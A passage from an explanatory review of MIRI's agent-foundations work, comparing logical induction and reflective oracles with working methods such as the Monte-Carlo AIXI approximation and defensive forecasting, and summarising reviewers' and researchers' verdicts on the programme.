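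### How much of logical induction survives

Dragonevskiy's training resembles the experiment proposed in 2016 in that it has a narrow subject and fast traders, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities until the traders make little money. The main difference is where the knowledge comes from. In logical induction the traders supply all of it, and those that have been right gain wealth and influence. In Dragonevskiy's training a trained language model supplies the probabilities, and the trader only detects inconsistencies among them. No trader carries its winnings from one day to the next.

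The experiments also use only a few traders of fixed kinds, and the experimenters give them the logical relations to bet on. GPT-4o wrote the negations for Paleka and colleagues, and Dragonevskiy generated them from templates. A logical inductor, by contrast, has to discover which sentences are related.

The theorems about logical induction don't apply to these experiments, because the proofs depend on traders that the experiments leave out. For example, the proof that prices settle down relies on a trader that buys low and sells high over many days.

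A much weaker guarantee does apply. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result to show that moving a set of probabilities to the nearest consistent ones always lowers their total squared error, whichever claims turn out to be true. With 60% on a claim and 60% on its negation, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and moving both to 50% lowers the total to 0.50. The improvement is only 0.01 per question, and it falls to 0.0025 if the claim and its negation start at 50% and 60%.

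Gains of this size are hard to detect in a few hundred forecasts, which may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement. They used a different rule to find the consistent probabilities, but the effect should be similar. The guarantee also covers only the total, so if a model answers a question well and its negation badly, reconciling the two can make the good answer worse. When Dragonevskiy applied this kind of correction to an untrained model, the share of correct answers rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a claim and its negation but fell by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases.

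Logical induction's contribution to this work is modest. The idea of using guaranteed losses to detect inconsistent beliefs goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti around 1930. Dragonevskiy credits Garrabrant and colleagues with anticipating the use of limited traders, but Paleka and colleagues don't cite the logical induction paper.

Neither method makes a model more transparent, since its answers still come from a network that nobody designed in detail. The bets do help locate faults. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was consistent about capital cities, but bets on its answers about mountain heights and river lengths made median profits of 43 and 48 cents, respectively. Supporters of deconfusion hoped for this sort of practical use, though it requires only the old idea of a sure loss.

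### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

A direct test of the task that logical induction describes would have a model estimate the probability that each of many unproved statements is true, and score the estimates as proofs and refutations arrive. Election forecasts don't test this. There seems to be no published test of the direct kind from 2025 or 2026, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

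The nearest study is *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve* (Khaitan, Ortega and Arora, 2026). Khaitan and colleagues gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces using differential equations, to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and compared its stated chances of success with its results. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, though a couple of the proofs take some geometric facts for granted. They warn that the results come from an exploratory campaign and so don't measure the chance of success for a fixed amount of effort.

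The chance of solving a problem can be very different from the chance that the statement is true. A mathematician may be almost sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true and almost sure of not proving it this year. Whether a program will find a proof depends partly on the result of a long computation, so uncertainty about it is a form of logical uncertainty. An agent would need to handle this uncertainty when deciding what to work on. There are theorems about how logical inductors predict their own future beliefs, but they hold only in the long run.

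*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests whether language models can settle 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, written in Lean. It does not ask the models for probabilities. Models with a few simple tools settled 147 of the conjectures on a budget of $50 per attempt. On a random sample of 100, the best model settled 44 with $200 per attempt. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention.

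Someone could turn this benchmark into a test of logical uncertainty by asking a model for the probability that each conjecture is true before anyone attempted it, then checking how often the claims it put at about 80% turned out to be true. The proof attempts would serve as the deductive process. The score would cover only the conjectures that models could settle, which are probably the easier ones. But good probabilities would be most valuable for the 345 that remained open at $50 per attempt.

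### No running reflective oracle

There also seems to be no published implementation of a reflective oracle, even a toy one. Recent work remains theoretical. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) assumes an oracle and cites earlier proofs that one exists and can be limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extended the search for a limit-computable oracle to programs that can print more than two symbols, so the search has even more possibilities to check.

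The first few stages of the original search by Leike and colleagues would be easy to run. Stage 5 has five queries with 33 possible answers each, or about 39 million tables, and a laptop could check them all. But the search runs each program for only five steps at that stage, so most programs would not have done anything interesting yet. By stage 10, there are about 10³⁰ tables.

The version for a finite set of queries is more promising. The program that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite needs only one query, which becomes a game with three players. A few programs that predict one another would give a somewhat larger game, which existing software for finding Nash equilibria could probably solve. This demonstration would be about as modest as the two-update example for logical induction, but it would show programs consulting an oracle about each other and getting consistent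 answers.

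## Related theories that did lead to working programs

Researchers have turned two related theories, AIXI and defensive forecasting, into programs that run on ordinary computers. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is a fair precedent for the hope that an impractical ideal can lead to a practical method. Defensive forecasting sets a probability at which a bettor cannot profit, as MarketMaker does, but finds it with a short search.

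### A small agent based on AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues replaced AIXI's weighing of every program and its search of every possible future with methods that can run on a workstation.

The agent uses *context trees* in place of programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, based on how often a 1 has followed them before. The number of bits it uses can depend on their values. One small tree in the paper uses only the last bit if it is a 1, but the last two if it is a 0. After 1110, this tree gives the next bit a 30% chance of being a 1. The agent considers every tree up to a chosen depth and, like Solomonoff induction, halves a tree's weight for each extra bit in its description.

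There are 26 trees of depth three or less, 458,330 of depth five or less, and about 200 billion of depth six or less. In most of the games, the agent used trees with a depth of 64 or 96. *Context tree weighting*, a data compression method that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, made this possible. Different trees share most of their branches, so the program stores one large tree and works from the bottom up. At each branching point, it adds half the probability it would get by stopping there to half the product of the probabilities from the two branches below. The result is exactly the weighted sum over all the trees, and the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

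Suppose there are just two trees with equal weights. Tree A ignores the past and tree B looks at the last bit. Both estimate the chance of a 1 as

(number of 1s seen + 1/2) / (number of bits seen + 1),

except that tree B keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The data are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with the first bit taken as given. Tree A gave the other four bits a probability of 3/128, and tree B gave them 9/64, or six times as much. By Bayes' theorem, tree B's weight rises from 1/2 to 6/7. Tree B now puts the chance of a 1 at 5/6 and tree A puts it at 1/2, so the mixture predicts a 1 with probability 11/14, or about 79%.

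For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. In the team's version of Pac-Man, there are four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so an exact search four moves ahead would have to consider about 5 × 10²¹ futures, even without counting the different rewards. The agent samples 500 futures. It draws each observation from the context trees' predictions, and it favours actions that did well in earlier samples, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Once a sample goes beyond the part of the search tree already built, the agent picks random actions until it reaches its horizon. It then uses the total reward to update its value estimate for every choice along the path. With more samples, these estimates converge to the values an exact search would give.

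### The games it learned

Nobody told the agent the rules of any game. It sent actions and received observations and rewards, all as strings of bits. It first learned each game by playing with many random moves. Veness and colleagues then turned off the random moves and measured its average reward over 5,000 moves.

| Game | Moves of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|
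| Maze of four cells in a row, all looking alike | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger: find out which of two doors hides a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger: the same, but the agent must stand up first | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid, all cells looking alike | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
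| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable player | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

These scores are close to the best possible. In Kuhn poker, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which limits any player to an average of 1/18, or about 0.056. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The agent also did at least as well as two other learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every game those programs could run.

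The games mostly tested learning rather than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compares only the first move of each sampled future, the scores barely changed in seven of the eight games. The exception was extended tiger, where the agent has to listen while sitting down, then stand up, then open a door. The simpler method scored −0.97 in that game, compared with 3.97 for the tree search.

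Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent had to eat pellets in a 17 × 17 maze while avoiding four ghosts. It observed only 16 bits per move, which encoded the walls next to it, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for a pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught.

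The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score rose with experience and with the number of sampled futures. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* charts the agent's test scores after learning on a scale from −4 to 2 points per move. Nobody knows the best possible score, but 2 points per move would mean eating roughly three pellets every ten moves, apart from bonuses and penalties.

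### The guarantees that survived

AIXI's predictions converge to the right ones in every computable world. If the shortest program for the world is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors add up to at most about 693, however long the agent runs. Veness and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a much smaller class of worlds, in which the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent steps and the rules never change. In these worlds, the total squared error grows logarithmically with the number of moves, so the average error approaches zero. The agent's estimates of how much reward a fixed strategy will earn improve at a similar rate.

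Acting well is harder than predicting well, even for AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues explain that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its initial weights are bad. It can get stuck in a routine, as the Bayesian players did in Leike and colleagues' coin game.

Veness and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only worlds where no mistake is permanent. In these worlds, an ideal agent that mixes a list of models can get arbitrarily close to the best long-run average reward, given a long enough life. They concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous" for their own agent, because its predictor mixes a continuous range of probabilities instead of a list. The restriction also matters for safety, because the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that worried MIRI's researchers.

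Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's way of exploring with random moves. In principle, a Bayesian planner tries something new exactly when the information is worth the lost reward, but calculating this is intractable unless the agent looks only a few moves ahead. In Pac-Man, the chance of a random move started at almost 100% and was still about 37% after 100,000 moves.

The agent nevertheless passes most of the tests for a component. It is computable, it chooses actions, the computation per move doesn't grow with its age, and it has stated guarantees for a known class of worlds. It is also easier to inspect than a logical inductor, because each prediction of a bit is a weighted average of about a hundred frequencies, one for each length of memory, and a designer could look them all up. But a Pac-Man move takes 26 bits, so the longest memory, 96 bits, covers less than four moves. Veness and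 colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Cheaper successors and no famous descendants

Later versions needed less computation because they dropped parts of AIXI. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) used a random search to pick one good context tree instead of averaging over all of them. Their program was competitive with the 2009 agent and used less time and memory. The program in *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) matched the 2009 agent's quality on six problems, including Pac-Man, in about a tenth of the time.

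*Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes a program that directly estimates how much reward each action will lead to and no longer predicts observations. On Pac-Man it earned a comparable average reward with less than half the computing time and 36 times less memory. But it lost the theoretical guarantee of eventually picking the best way to summarise its past. That guarantee holds provided that the frequencies of events settle down, which Daswani and colleagues could not ensure because their agent keeps changing its behaviour as it learns.

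Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, enlarged the class of models instead. Their agent's trees can branch on properties of the whole history, expressed in a formal logic, rather than only on recent bits. A separate procedure chooses which properties to use, and a generalised form of context tree weighting still averages over the models exactly. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks.

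No leading AI system seems to descend from the 2009 agent. AlphaGo is the closest candidate, since it also searches by sampling, and David Silver worked on both. But Veness and colleagues adapted the agent's search from a 2006 algorithm called UCT, which Go programs were already using. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes practical approximations of AIXI as "a key area of interest" and cites Veness and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI to define the upper limit of intelligence, but calls the related algorithms "still impractical".

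AIXI has therefore done for its field roughly what Soares hoped an ideal would do. It gave researchers a definition to approximate and a way to describe what each approximation lost, but it has not yet led to anything like Deep Blue.

### Forecasting by correcting past mistakes

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed defensive forecasting in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an elementary account. A forecaster repeatedly gives a probability for an event and then learns whether it happened. An opponent may choose each outcome after seeing the forecast.

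Before the first forecast, the designer chooses some *features*, numbers that can depend on the circumstances and on the forecast itself. The forecaster aims to make its errors, multiplied by each feature, average about zero. With the constant 1 as a feature, forecasts can't be too high or too low on average. Adding the forecast p as a feature means they also can't tend to be too high when p is high and too low when p is low, or the reverse.

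For each new event, the forecaster calculates

S(p) = Σ (feature products for p and the past forecast p_s) × (y_s − p_s), summed over all past events s,

where y_s is 1 if event s happened and 0 if it didn't. For the features 1 and p, the "feature products" add up to 1 + p × p_s. We can think of S(p) as the number of shares that a bettor would buy at price p after studying the forecaster's mistakes. Then the forecaster follows a simple rule:

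- If S(1) is zero or more, it forecasts 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, it forecasts 0.
- Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so a continuous S must be zero somewhere in between. The forecaster finds this point by repeatedly halving the interval and uses it as the forecast.

At a MarketMaker fixed point, the bettor either buys at $1, sells at $0, or does nothing, and it can't profit in any of these cases.

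Suppose the forecaster predicts rain using the features 1 and p, and starts with a forecast of 50%. It rains, so the error is +0.5 and S(p) = 0.5 + 0.25p. This is positive at p = 1, so the second forecast is 100%. The second day is dry, so the error is −1 and S(p) becomes −0.5 − 0.75p. This is negative at p = 0, so the third forecast is 0%. It rains on the third day, so the error is +1 and S(p) becomes 0.5 − 0.75p. The bettor would buy below two thirds and sell above it, so the fourth forecast is 67%.

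The early forecasts are wild, but Perdomo and Recht prove a bound that holds after any number of forecasts T, whatever the outcomes. If the length of the list of features, treated as a vector, is never more than M, the average of error times features has length at most

M/√T.

In the rain example, M is √2, so after 20,000 forecasts both averages are within 0.01 of zero. The logical induction criterion gives no such bound for any date. Each forecast also takes little computation. The forecaster keeps a running total for each feature, so the time per forecast is roughly proportional to the number of features, and the halving search only needs to find an approximate answer.

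### Good scores without foresight

Useless forecasts can satisfy the bound. Perdomo and Recht show that with only the constant feature and a first forecast of 0, the method repeats the previous outcome. If it rains on alternate days, starting with the first, this forecaster is wrong every day, yet after T days its average forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at most 1/T. The guarantee is only as good as the features, and there is no theorem for determining in advance which ones will capture a pattern.

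The guarantee becomes more useful with better features. One choice of features makes the forecasts' total squared error almost as small as that of the best linear formula chosen after seeing all the data. Another gives a form of calibration that limits the errors across every smooth range of forecasts at once. This second choice uses infinitely many features, and the forecaster calculates their products directly with a formula called a kernel. But it then has to go back over all its earlier forecasts to make a new one, so each forecast takes longer than the last.

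An agent can also use the forecasts to make decisions, by choosing whichever action would be best if the forecast were the true probability. If losses range from 0 to 1 and vary continuously with the forecast in the way the theorem requires, then after 10,000 decisions the agent's average loss is at most about 0.03 higher than that of the best single action. This comparison uses the outcomes that actually occurred, so if the agent's actions influence the outcomes, it doesn't show what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Logical inductors have the same limitation.

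### A 2026 method that competes with larger ones

In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) apply the idea to *boosting*, which builds an accurate predictor from weak ones that may be only slightly better than guessing. Their Defensive Booster runs a single weak learner, while the methods they compare it against run 100 at once.

In each round, the weak learner bets on the direction of the forecaster's next error. A second bettor checks whether the errors are related to the forecasts, for instance because the forecasts are too extreme. The program weights each bettor by its past results and picks the probability at which their combined bet changes from buying to selling. Over time, the forecaster's errors become almost unrelated to anything a weak predictor could detect.

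Noarov and Roth prove that the gap between the Brier score and that of the best combination of weak predictors shrinks like 1/√T. They also prove that the error rate becomes small if some weak predictor has an edge over guessing under every weighting of the examples that doesn't put most of the weight on a few of them. With an edge of 0.1, meaning the predictor is right 55% of the time, reaching a 5% error rate takes roughly 2,000 rounds, times constant and logarithmic factors.

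If the error stays high, weighting each round by the size of its error gives a set of cases on which no available weak predictor does noticeably better than guessing. A designer can study those cases to look for a better kind of predictor. This transparency is modest, but neither logical induction nor reflective oracles provide it.

In August 2026, Noarov and Roth reported tests on four real streams of yes-or-no outcomes, called Electricity, Occupancy, Airlines and Bank. The Defensive Booster had the lowest Brier score on Electricity and Occupancy, where it did substantially better than a combination of four rival methods that together ran 400 weak learners. It practically tied with that combination on Airlines and came within 0.001 of it on Bank. The rival boosting methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round. On three further streams, where the task was to predict a number, the Defensive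 Booster's squared error was 17% to 29% lower than that of the one rival method tested. Seven streams are a small sample, but they are ordinary forecasting data, not toy problems.

### What made these methods affordable

The two theories resemble logical induction mathematically, but neither grew out of it. The AIXI approximation and defensive forecasting are both older, and Perdomo and Recht trace the idea of prediction as a game back to Abraham Wald in 1945. Noarov and Roth build on boosting and on Vovk's work.

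These programs need less computation partly because they consider fewer hypotheses. The 2009 agent replaces all programs with context trees, which always produce a prediction, so the halting problem never arises. Defensive forecasting replaces all efficient traders with a list of features or a single weak learner. Like a logical inductor, the forecaster must still do more computation than the bettor it defends against, but it only has to evaluate one bettor's formula about twenty times.

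Defensive forecasting also answers one question at a time, whereas MarketMaker has to find a whole list of prices at once. For a single price, Brouwer's theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous curve can't go from above zero to below it without crossing zero. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's simpler market uses the same simplification.

Both methods also get feedback on every prediction. The formula for S(p) uses the outcomes of past events, and the context trees count bits that have already arrived. Budgeter has no outcomes for unproved sentences, so it has to check every plausible world.

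These savings don't help much with reflective oracles. A binary search would find the one probability needed for the self-contradicting program. But when several programs query the oracle about one another, its answers depend on each other, so it has to determine them together. Later outcomes can't correct those answers either, because a reflective oracle only has to be consistent.

The 2009 agent avoided the grain-of-truth problem, which reflective oracles address, because its opponents were simple. They played at random, followed a fixed bias or used a fixed poker strategy. The problem would arise if two copies of the agent played each other, because each would face an opponent that keeps learning and searches ahead, while the agent's theorems cover only unchanging environments.

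Defensive forecasting could be applied to some logical questions without any new theory, since the bound does not depend on where the outcomes come from. For example, a designer could forecast whether each program in a long series prints 1 within a million steps, then run the program and record the answer. With the two features from the rain example, both averages would be within 0.01 of zero after 20,000 programs. This would be a weak guarantee about logical uncertainty, but it would hold after a known number of forecasts. The forecasts would save computation only if the designer could stop running some of the programs, and the bound would not cover those programs.

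## What reviewers and the researchers themselves concluded

The opinions of experts who studied MIRI's programme are weaker evidence than a proof or a working program, but they cover the relevance of the research, which a proof can't settle. The fullest record comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2016, it considered supporting MIRI with $1.5 million a year for two years, but instead recommended a single grant of $500,000 and published its reasons.

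### The papers under review in 2016

MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also wrote reviews, and two of them read each written paper. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. The advisors and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to discuss their findings.

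The five results were:

- *Inductive Coherence*, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that respects the logical relations between them. For example, claims known to exclude one another get probabilities that add up to at most 1.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a method for learning to predict the outputs of programs when the answers may arrive after any length of time.
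- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on approximation algorithms.
- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, in which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar programmed a theorem prover to reason, within limits, about its own proofs.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

No external reviewers assessed logical induction, because MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Reflective oracles were not reviewed. Soares had listed the 2016 grain-of-truth paper, which is based on them, among MIRI's top five results, and he expected it to impress outside reviewers more than the other four. It may have been left out because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff and wanted to avoid papers Christiano had co-written.

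The 2016 verdict is therefore mostly about close relatives of the two results.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They generally didn't believe solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

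In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of the theorem-prover paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The motivation was software that checks a new version of itself before installing it, but the reviewer pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a program of that kind.

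The reviews of *Inductive Coherence* matter most here, because logical induction grew out of that work. One external reviewer noted that the algorithm ran in double-exponential time. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, it needs about 10³⁰⁸ steps at n = 10. The same reviewer asked what use the probabilities would be to someone who had to decide soon, and suspected that no program could determine how close an early estimate was to its final value. There was also no obvious way to include prior beliefs.

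An advisor also objected that a reasoner with the paper's main property could still claim to be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself after more computation. The advisor added that a reasoner that missed some patterns could be perfectly safe if it knew how unsure it was. The advisor preferred research like the correction of Q-learning, a popular method for estimating how much reward an action will bring. Q-learning tends to overestimate this reward, and researchers had found a version that fixed the problem and performed better.

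Logical induction addresses some of these complaints, because it can take in new information and there are theorems about its calibration. But the objections about running time, early estimates and unproved certainty still apply.

The paper on delayed answers fared worst. One external reviewer found gaps in the main proof, and another thought the setting was too general for either theory or practice. Soares accepted that the proof was lax, and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

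### How much weight the verdicts deserve

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked Soares to predict the verdicts. Soares (2016) published his forecasts for the external reviewers, along with his replies, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

| Paper | Chance of "bad" | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "good" | What reviewers thought |
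|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Little enthusiasm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proof, small contribution |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

He was right about the general tone of the reviews but gave the most successful paper only a 10% chance of a good review. MIRI had also warned that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence of failure, though a group that had made no progress could give the same warning.

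Soares gave a better defence. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delayed answers was compelling alone, but said MIRI was interested because the simple method for respecting logic and the simple method for learning patterns didn't work together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which does both. The reviewers assessed the two papers fairly, but they couldn't have known what combining the methods would produce.

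Soares was less persuasive about running time. When a reviewer objected that an algorithm that enumerates proofs takes exponential time, he answered that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". It was starting from uncomputable ideals such as Solomonoff induction and working towards computable versions, so he saw a doubly exponential algorithm as progress mainly because it was computable. That is a reasonable standard for a theory, but it gives an engineer no reason to expect a usable component.

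Soares agreed with the advisors that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Unlike them, he thought that such systems would be much harder to make safe without that understanding, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He had in mind a shift as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning.

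In 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one new, very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy's advisors on balance remained sceptical of MIRI's research, but the funder now had a firmer basis for believing that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The review is good evidence that logical induction is serious work, but Open Philanthropy's announcement gave no detail about what the reviewer thought anyone could build with it.

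### Dewey's assessment

Dewey published his own view in 2017 and warned that some of it was very likely mistaken. He understood the programme as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of good reasoning. He knew of no one who had used such a description to design an AI system that avoided a problem, or to predict, explain or fix a problem in an existing one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest examples, but neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

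This is a fair challenge, although the small agent that Veness and colleagues derived from AIXI in 2009 shows that an ideal can at least guide a design. Dewey also acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough. He said serious attempts would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his estimate.

He also doubted that practical approximations would keep most of the properties that made the axioms attractive, though he had gathered no evidence. Later work mostly supports him. For example, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market takes less computation but has weaker guarantees.

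Describing a system as an approximation of an ideal might be correct but uninformative. Dewey's example was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and can learn to predict what comes next. In theory, someone might describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that might not help anyone understand how the network works or why it fails.

Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if people did relatively little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after counting other approaches. He thought the most promising of these was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. In his view, this fitted existing methods well and would leave the programme little to add.

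Dewey presented these percentages as his own judgement. He still favoured supporting enough of the work to find out whether it was more important than it looked, because few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

He was unsure how much to read into the lack of advocates among AI researchers. Philosophers he trusted thought highly of MIRI's work on decision theory, yet it had won few supporters in their profession. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, which could in principle also explain the lack of advocates in AI. But when he wrote, he had no comparable group of AI experts vouching for the rest of the programme. The positive review of logical induction was a small step towards having one.

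#### The value of basic science

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the programme. In the end he fell back on the simple argument that designers without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and that with an advanced system even small mistakes could be catastrophic. This argument rests on the value of understanding rather than on any particular failure. Dewey conceded that basic science has an outstanding record of finding important truths that would have been hard to predict, citing Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing.

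This concession is important but easy to overrate. The list includes only people whose work succeeded, so it doesn't show how often research that looks equally abstract leads nowhere, which a funder would need to know.

#### Soares's reply

Soares thought this was a decent summary, but he changed its emphasis to his worry about early choices that look minor and later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He didn't expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs or think it had to be. He said a serious flaw would most likely result in a system that didn't work.

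He said AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and the combination added little. His preferred precedents were Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl. He expected a good formal account of logical uncertainty to be useful in much the way Bayesian justifications are in machine learning.

Dewey asked which failures a given topic in the programme would prevent. Soares answered, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, that the research should help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once. Basic understanding may well work that way, but the claim is very hard to check because nobody can point to a specific fault that logical induction was supposed to fix and see whether it did.

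### Which arguments need a buildable part

Rice and Manheim's four arguments for the programme are *incidental utility*, *deconfusion*, *precise specification* and *prediction*. Only precise specification, the plan to build an agent from a theory, requires working components. If nobody can turn logical induction or reflective oracles into usable parts, this argument can no longer rely on its two best-known results.

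Incidental utility is the claim that the research adds something to AI safety, whether or not it deserves priority. Wei Dai thinks studying decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could fail, even if no one builds anything from that research. But he has also argued that such research could do net harm by speeding up AI more than it helps safety, and he gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

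Deconfusion doesn't require a buildable component, since a theorem about an impractically slow algorithm can still correct a mistaken idea about probability. But there may be better ways to become less confused. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that work on machine learning also clears up confusion, as might cognitive psychology. One commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* hoped for a rough theory of intelligence but doubted that precise mathematics was the way to reach it.

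The prediction argument doesn't require anyone to build an agent from the theory, but neither logical induction nor reflective oracles would let people predict an arbitrary AI system. The theorems about logical induction, for instance, cover only logical inductors.

All of the arguments except incidental utility include the claim that advanced AI can't be made safe without this research. Someone can accept that logical induction cleared up a confusion and still reject that claim. In Rice and Manheim's summary, the whole case also depends on research into making machine-learning systems safe being unlikely to succeed. Dewey rejected this condition, so his estimate fell from 20% to 10%.

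### MIRI's own account

By 2018, MIRI was clearly justifying this work as deconfusion. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that solving the agent-foundations problems was meant to give future developers a clearer view of the alignment problem, not to tell them directly how to build a well-aligned AI. He listed logical induction and reflective oracles among the conceptual advances to which MIRI had contributed. He said logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, though not a full answer.

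Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said that logical induction involved "no practical engineering at all". She added that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as mostly inane.

This position predates the reviews. In 2016, Soares wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that building such systems out of self-reasoning theorem provers was not the goal. So showing that logical induction can't be run does not refute what MIRI's leadership claimed for it in those years. Their remaining claim is that it made people less confused in a way that will matter later, and Soares admitted that the support for this was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations.

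#### The attempt to build something transparent

In 2017 MIRI also began research that involved writing software and hiring engineers, alongside its work on agent foundations. One aim was a new foundation for optimisation, the process of searching for better solutions. It would be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent. Soares didn't expect it to compete with existing methods for some time, but he reported that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

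Two years later, MIRI reported limited progress on these directions in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) and said that its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. The LessWrong version of the update, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, quotes Soares saying that the directions had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to make them their main focus. MIRI confirmed in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling them back.

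This failure is more directly relevant to whether a transparent agent can be built than any review of a theorem, because transparency was an explicit design goal. But MIRI had decided not to share the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea was wrong, the team was too small or three years was too short.

It also wasn't a verdict on logical induction or reflective oracles. Agent-foundations research had continued in parallel. In 2020 MIRI singled out two pieces of public work in a similar mathematical style. Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describe the boundary between an agent and its world, and Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe their surroundings.

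### Short deadlines and trained networks

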